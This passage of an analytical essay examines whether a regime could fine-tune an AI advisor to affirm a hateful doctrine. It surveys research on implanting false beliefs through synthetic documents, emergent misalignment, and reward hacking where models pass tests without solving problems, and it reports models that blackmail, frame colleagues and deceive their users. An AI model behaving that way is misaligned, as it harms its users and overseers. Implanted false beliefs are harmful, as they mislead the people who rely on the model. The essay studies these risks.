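The general ability score combines results on hard knowledge questions, following instructions and using software tools. Fine-tuning the finished model lowered this score by 15 points. Grafting lowered it by less than one point, although it implanted the claims slightly less firmly. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early, when belief was about as strong as in the grafted model, still left the score at only 66.3.

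The last column measures what Nutter and colleagues call reality drift, in which models fine-tuned on invented documents start treating unrelated fictions as real. In a related experiment that trained unusual habits into the same model, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. Such drift would be a problem for a ruler who wanted to use the model for intelligence analysis.

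Other results also suggest that much of the damage is avoidable. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) reported some loss of ability in their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. A reader replied that his team had avoided this by training on the documents before teaching the model to follow instructions.

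This approach has a drawback for a ruler, because later training can weaken what the model learned. Nutter and colleagues tested a model whose developers had trained it on documents about good values. Before the model learned to follow instructions, it never used blackmail in a test scenario, but afterwards it did so 31.5% of the time. Adding the same lesson to the finished model reduced this to 1.2%. Skilled engineers could therefore probably give a ruler a model that professed a few false claims and was still almost as capable as before.

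None of these studies trained a model on a whole ideology and then tested how well it forecast the behaviour of the people the ideology maligned, so none measured the loss that would matter most to him. Their ability tests were mostly unrelated to the false claims. The closest evidence comes from the estimates of bakery budgets and altitudes, where the researchers counted a wrong answer as a success because it showed that the belief had spread.

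### Forecasting the output of a people the doctrine calls inferior

Suppose a doctrine holds that a certain minority cannot do skilled work, and the state bars its million workers from skilled jobs. Each of them produces $10,000 a year, while a skilled worker produces $30,000. In fact the minority is as able as anyone else, and a fifth of its workers would move into skilled jobs if the law allowed it. (All these figures are invented.)

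| What the ruler asks | Answer based on the doctrine | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will the minority produce next year if nothing changes? | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| How much more would it produce each year if the law let it do skilled work? | Nothing | $4 billion |
| What do a million workers from the same people produce in a neighbouring country that doesn't restrict them? | $10 billion | $14 billion |
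| Do these people deserve to be poor? | Yes | No forecast can settle this |

A model can correctly forecast next year from last year's figures alone, whatever its stated view of the minority. The doctrine causes errors when the ruler considers changing something. A model that deeply believed it would not predict the extra $4 billion that would come from 200,000 workers moving into jobs where each produces $20,000 more. It would also underestimate the neighbour's output by more than a quarter, which could be disastrous if the ruler was planning an invasion.

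Whether the minority deserves to be poor is a moral question, so a model could give the doctrine's answer without getting any numbers wrong. The same is true of untestable premises, such as a claim that God cursed the minority's ancestors. If a regime's doctrine consisted mostly of such premises, an advisor trained to affirm it would lose little accuracy.

Engineers could repair some forecasts by adding excuses to the doctrine. For instance, they might explain the neighbour's $14 billion by adding that foreign managers do all the thinking. The model would then give the right figure for the neighbour but wrongly predict that output would collapse if the managers left. With enough excuses, it might forecast everything correctly, and the doctrine would remain only as a reason for keeping the minority out of good jobs.

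Physicists in Nazi Germany could use relativity without making claims about Jews, because its equations don't involve people. An economist can't avoid such claims as easily, because what people produce depends partly on their abilities.

A model might still separate doctrine from practical work by accident. Højmark and Scheurer found that their models often stated an implanted fact correctly when asked directly, but did not use it while working on a task. This was a problem for researchers who wanted the models to act on the fact. A ruler might welcome an advisor that recited the doctrine on request but did not apply it when planning a factory. But shallow beliefs like this are unreliable, and the researchers could get the models to act on them more often by using different training documents.

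The ruler's simplest solution would be to keep two AIs, one that affirms the doctrine and an honest one for the planning ministry. The planners would learn that the law costs the country $4 billion a year. They could stay quiet about it, as Soviet statisticians did about their own figures, and the ruler might never learn the cost of his doctrine.

A ruler who fell behind more honest rivals might still stay in power. Althaus and colleagues point out that North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion but can deter an attack by threatening enormous damage. They also suggest that future technology may favour defenders. A ruler who controlled the whole world would have no competitors, though his mistakes would still harm his subjects.

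### Whether a hateful doctrine would stay contained

Training on a doctrine could also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

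A common explanation is that models learn many characters, including villains, from their training text. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards that character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that such shifts leave general abilities intact, so a ruler could not rely on ordinary ability tests to detect them.

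If this explanation is right, training a model on a hateful doctrine seems likely to make it misbehave more broadly. A totalitarian regime would apply the doctrine to medicine, law, history and schooling, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made broad misalignment worse. But the regime's engineers might be able to prevent this. In the same experiments, four unrelated kinds of harmful training acted on the same small part of the model's internal activity, and suppressing that part during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero.

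It also isn't clear that training on hateful books is enough to change a model's character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary human-written text can cause emergent misalignment. They concluded that relevant subject matter is not enough, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing typical of AI models also plays an important part. Adding *Mein Kampf* to the training data might therefore do less harm than training a chatbot to answer questions as Hitler would.

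Training a model on a doctrine might change its character even if the training data contained no hatred. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The trivia answers ranged from plausible mistakes to absurdities, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. Its general abilities hardly changed, but its internal activity shifted towards patterns that the researchers associate with dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

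Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained the model to accept false versions of 12 news events. One set of training data came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the other set, the answers described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and the model also believed it more. They suspect that misalignment comes from the conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true. Alternatively, bare assertions of absurd claims may read more like something a liar would write.

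Either way, the result is a problem for a ruler with an implausible doctrine. Training a model to recite claims it doesn't believe may make it dishonest in general. Training it on material that depicts a world where the doctrine is true can reduce this risk, but a model that believes the doctrine more deeply is also more likely to use it in forecasts. The study did not cover models that learn only to refuse or avoid a question, so a regime that mainly wants its model to stay silent about the doctrine might avoid the problem.

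Moral beliefs may be harder to change than they appear. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied a kind of cheating in which a model writes code that passes tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to cheat this way often become misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 56,000 documents saying that such cheating was compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses. Llama then spoke well of cheating and defended this view under pressure, so it seemed to have accepted the idea.

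But when the researchers taught the model to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The tests included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague for breaking the law. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the others between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents worked better when they created a new link, between cheating and certain ethical views, than when they had to override the existing link between cheating and bad character.

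Language models are trained on many texts in which people who call for extermination are villains. Further training on synthetic documents might get a model to call extermination noble while it still associates such calls with villains. If engineers then trained the model to help with a persecution, it might behave like a villain towards everyone, including the ruler. Nobody has run this experiment.

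Training on documents can affect a model's moral attitudes. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on documents meant to make it more compassionate towards animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations, and it lost no general ability. It also showed more concern for humans, whom the training had not targeted. If contempt spreads similarly, an AI trained to show contempt for one minority might also show less concern for other people.

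A fanatical ruler might not mind an AI that was cruel to strangers, but he would want it to be loyal and honest with him. The experiments on emergent misalignment should worry him, because the models gave many of their harmful and deceptive answers to their own users. An advisor that affirmed his doctrine might still lie to him about how the war was going.
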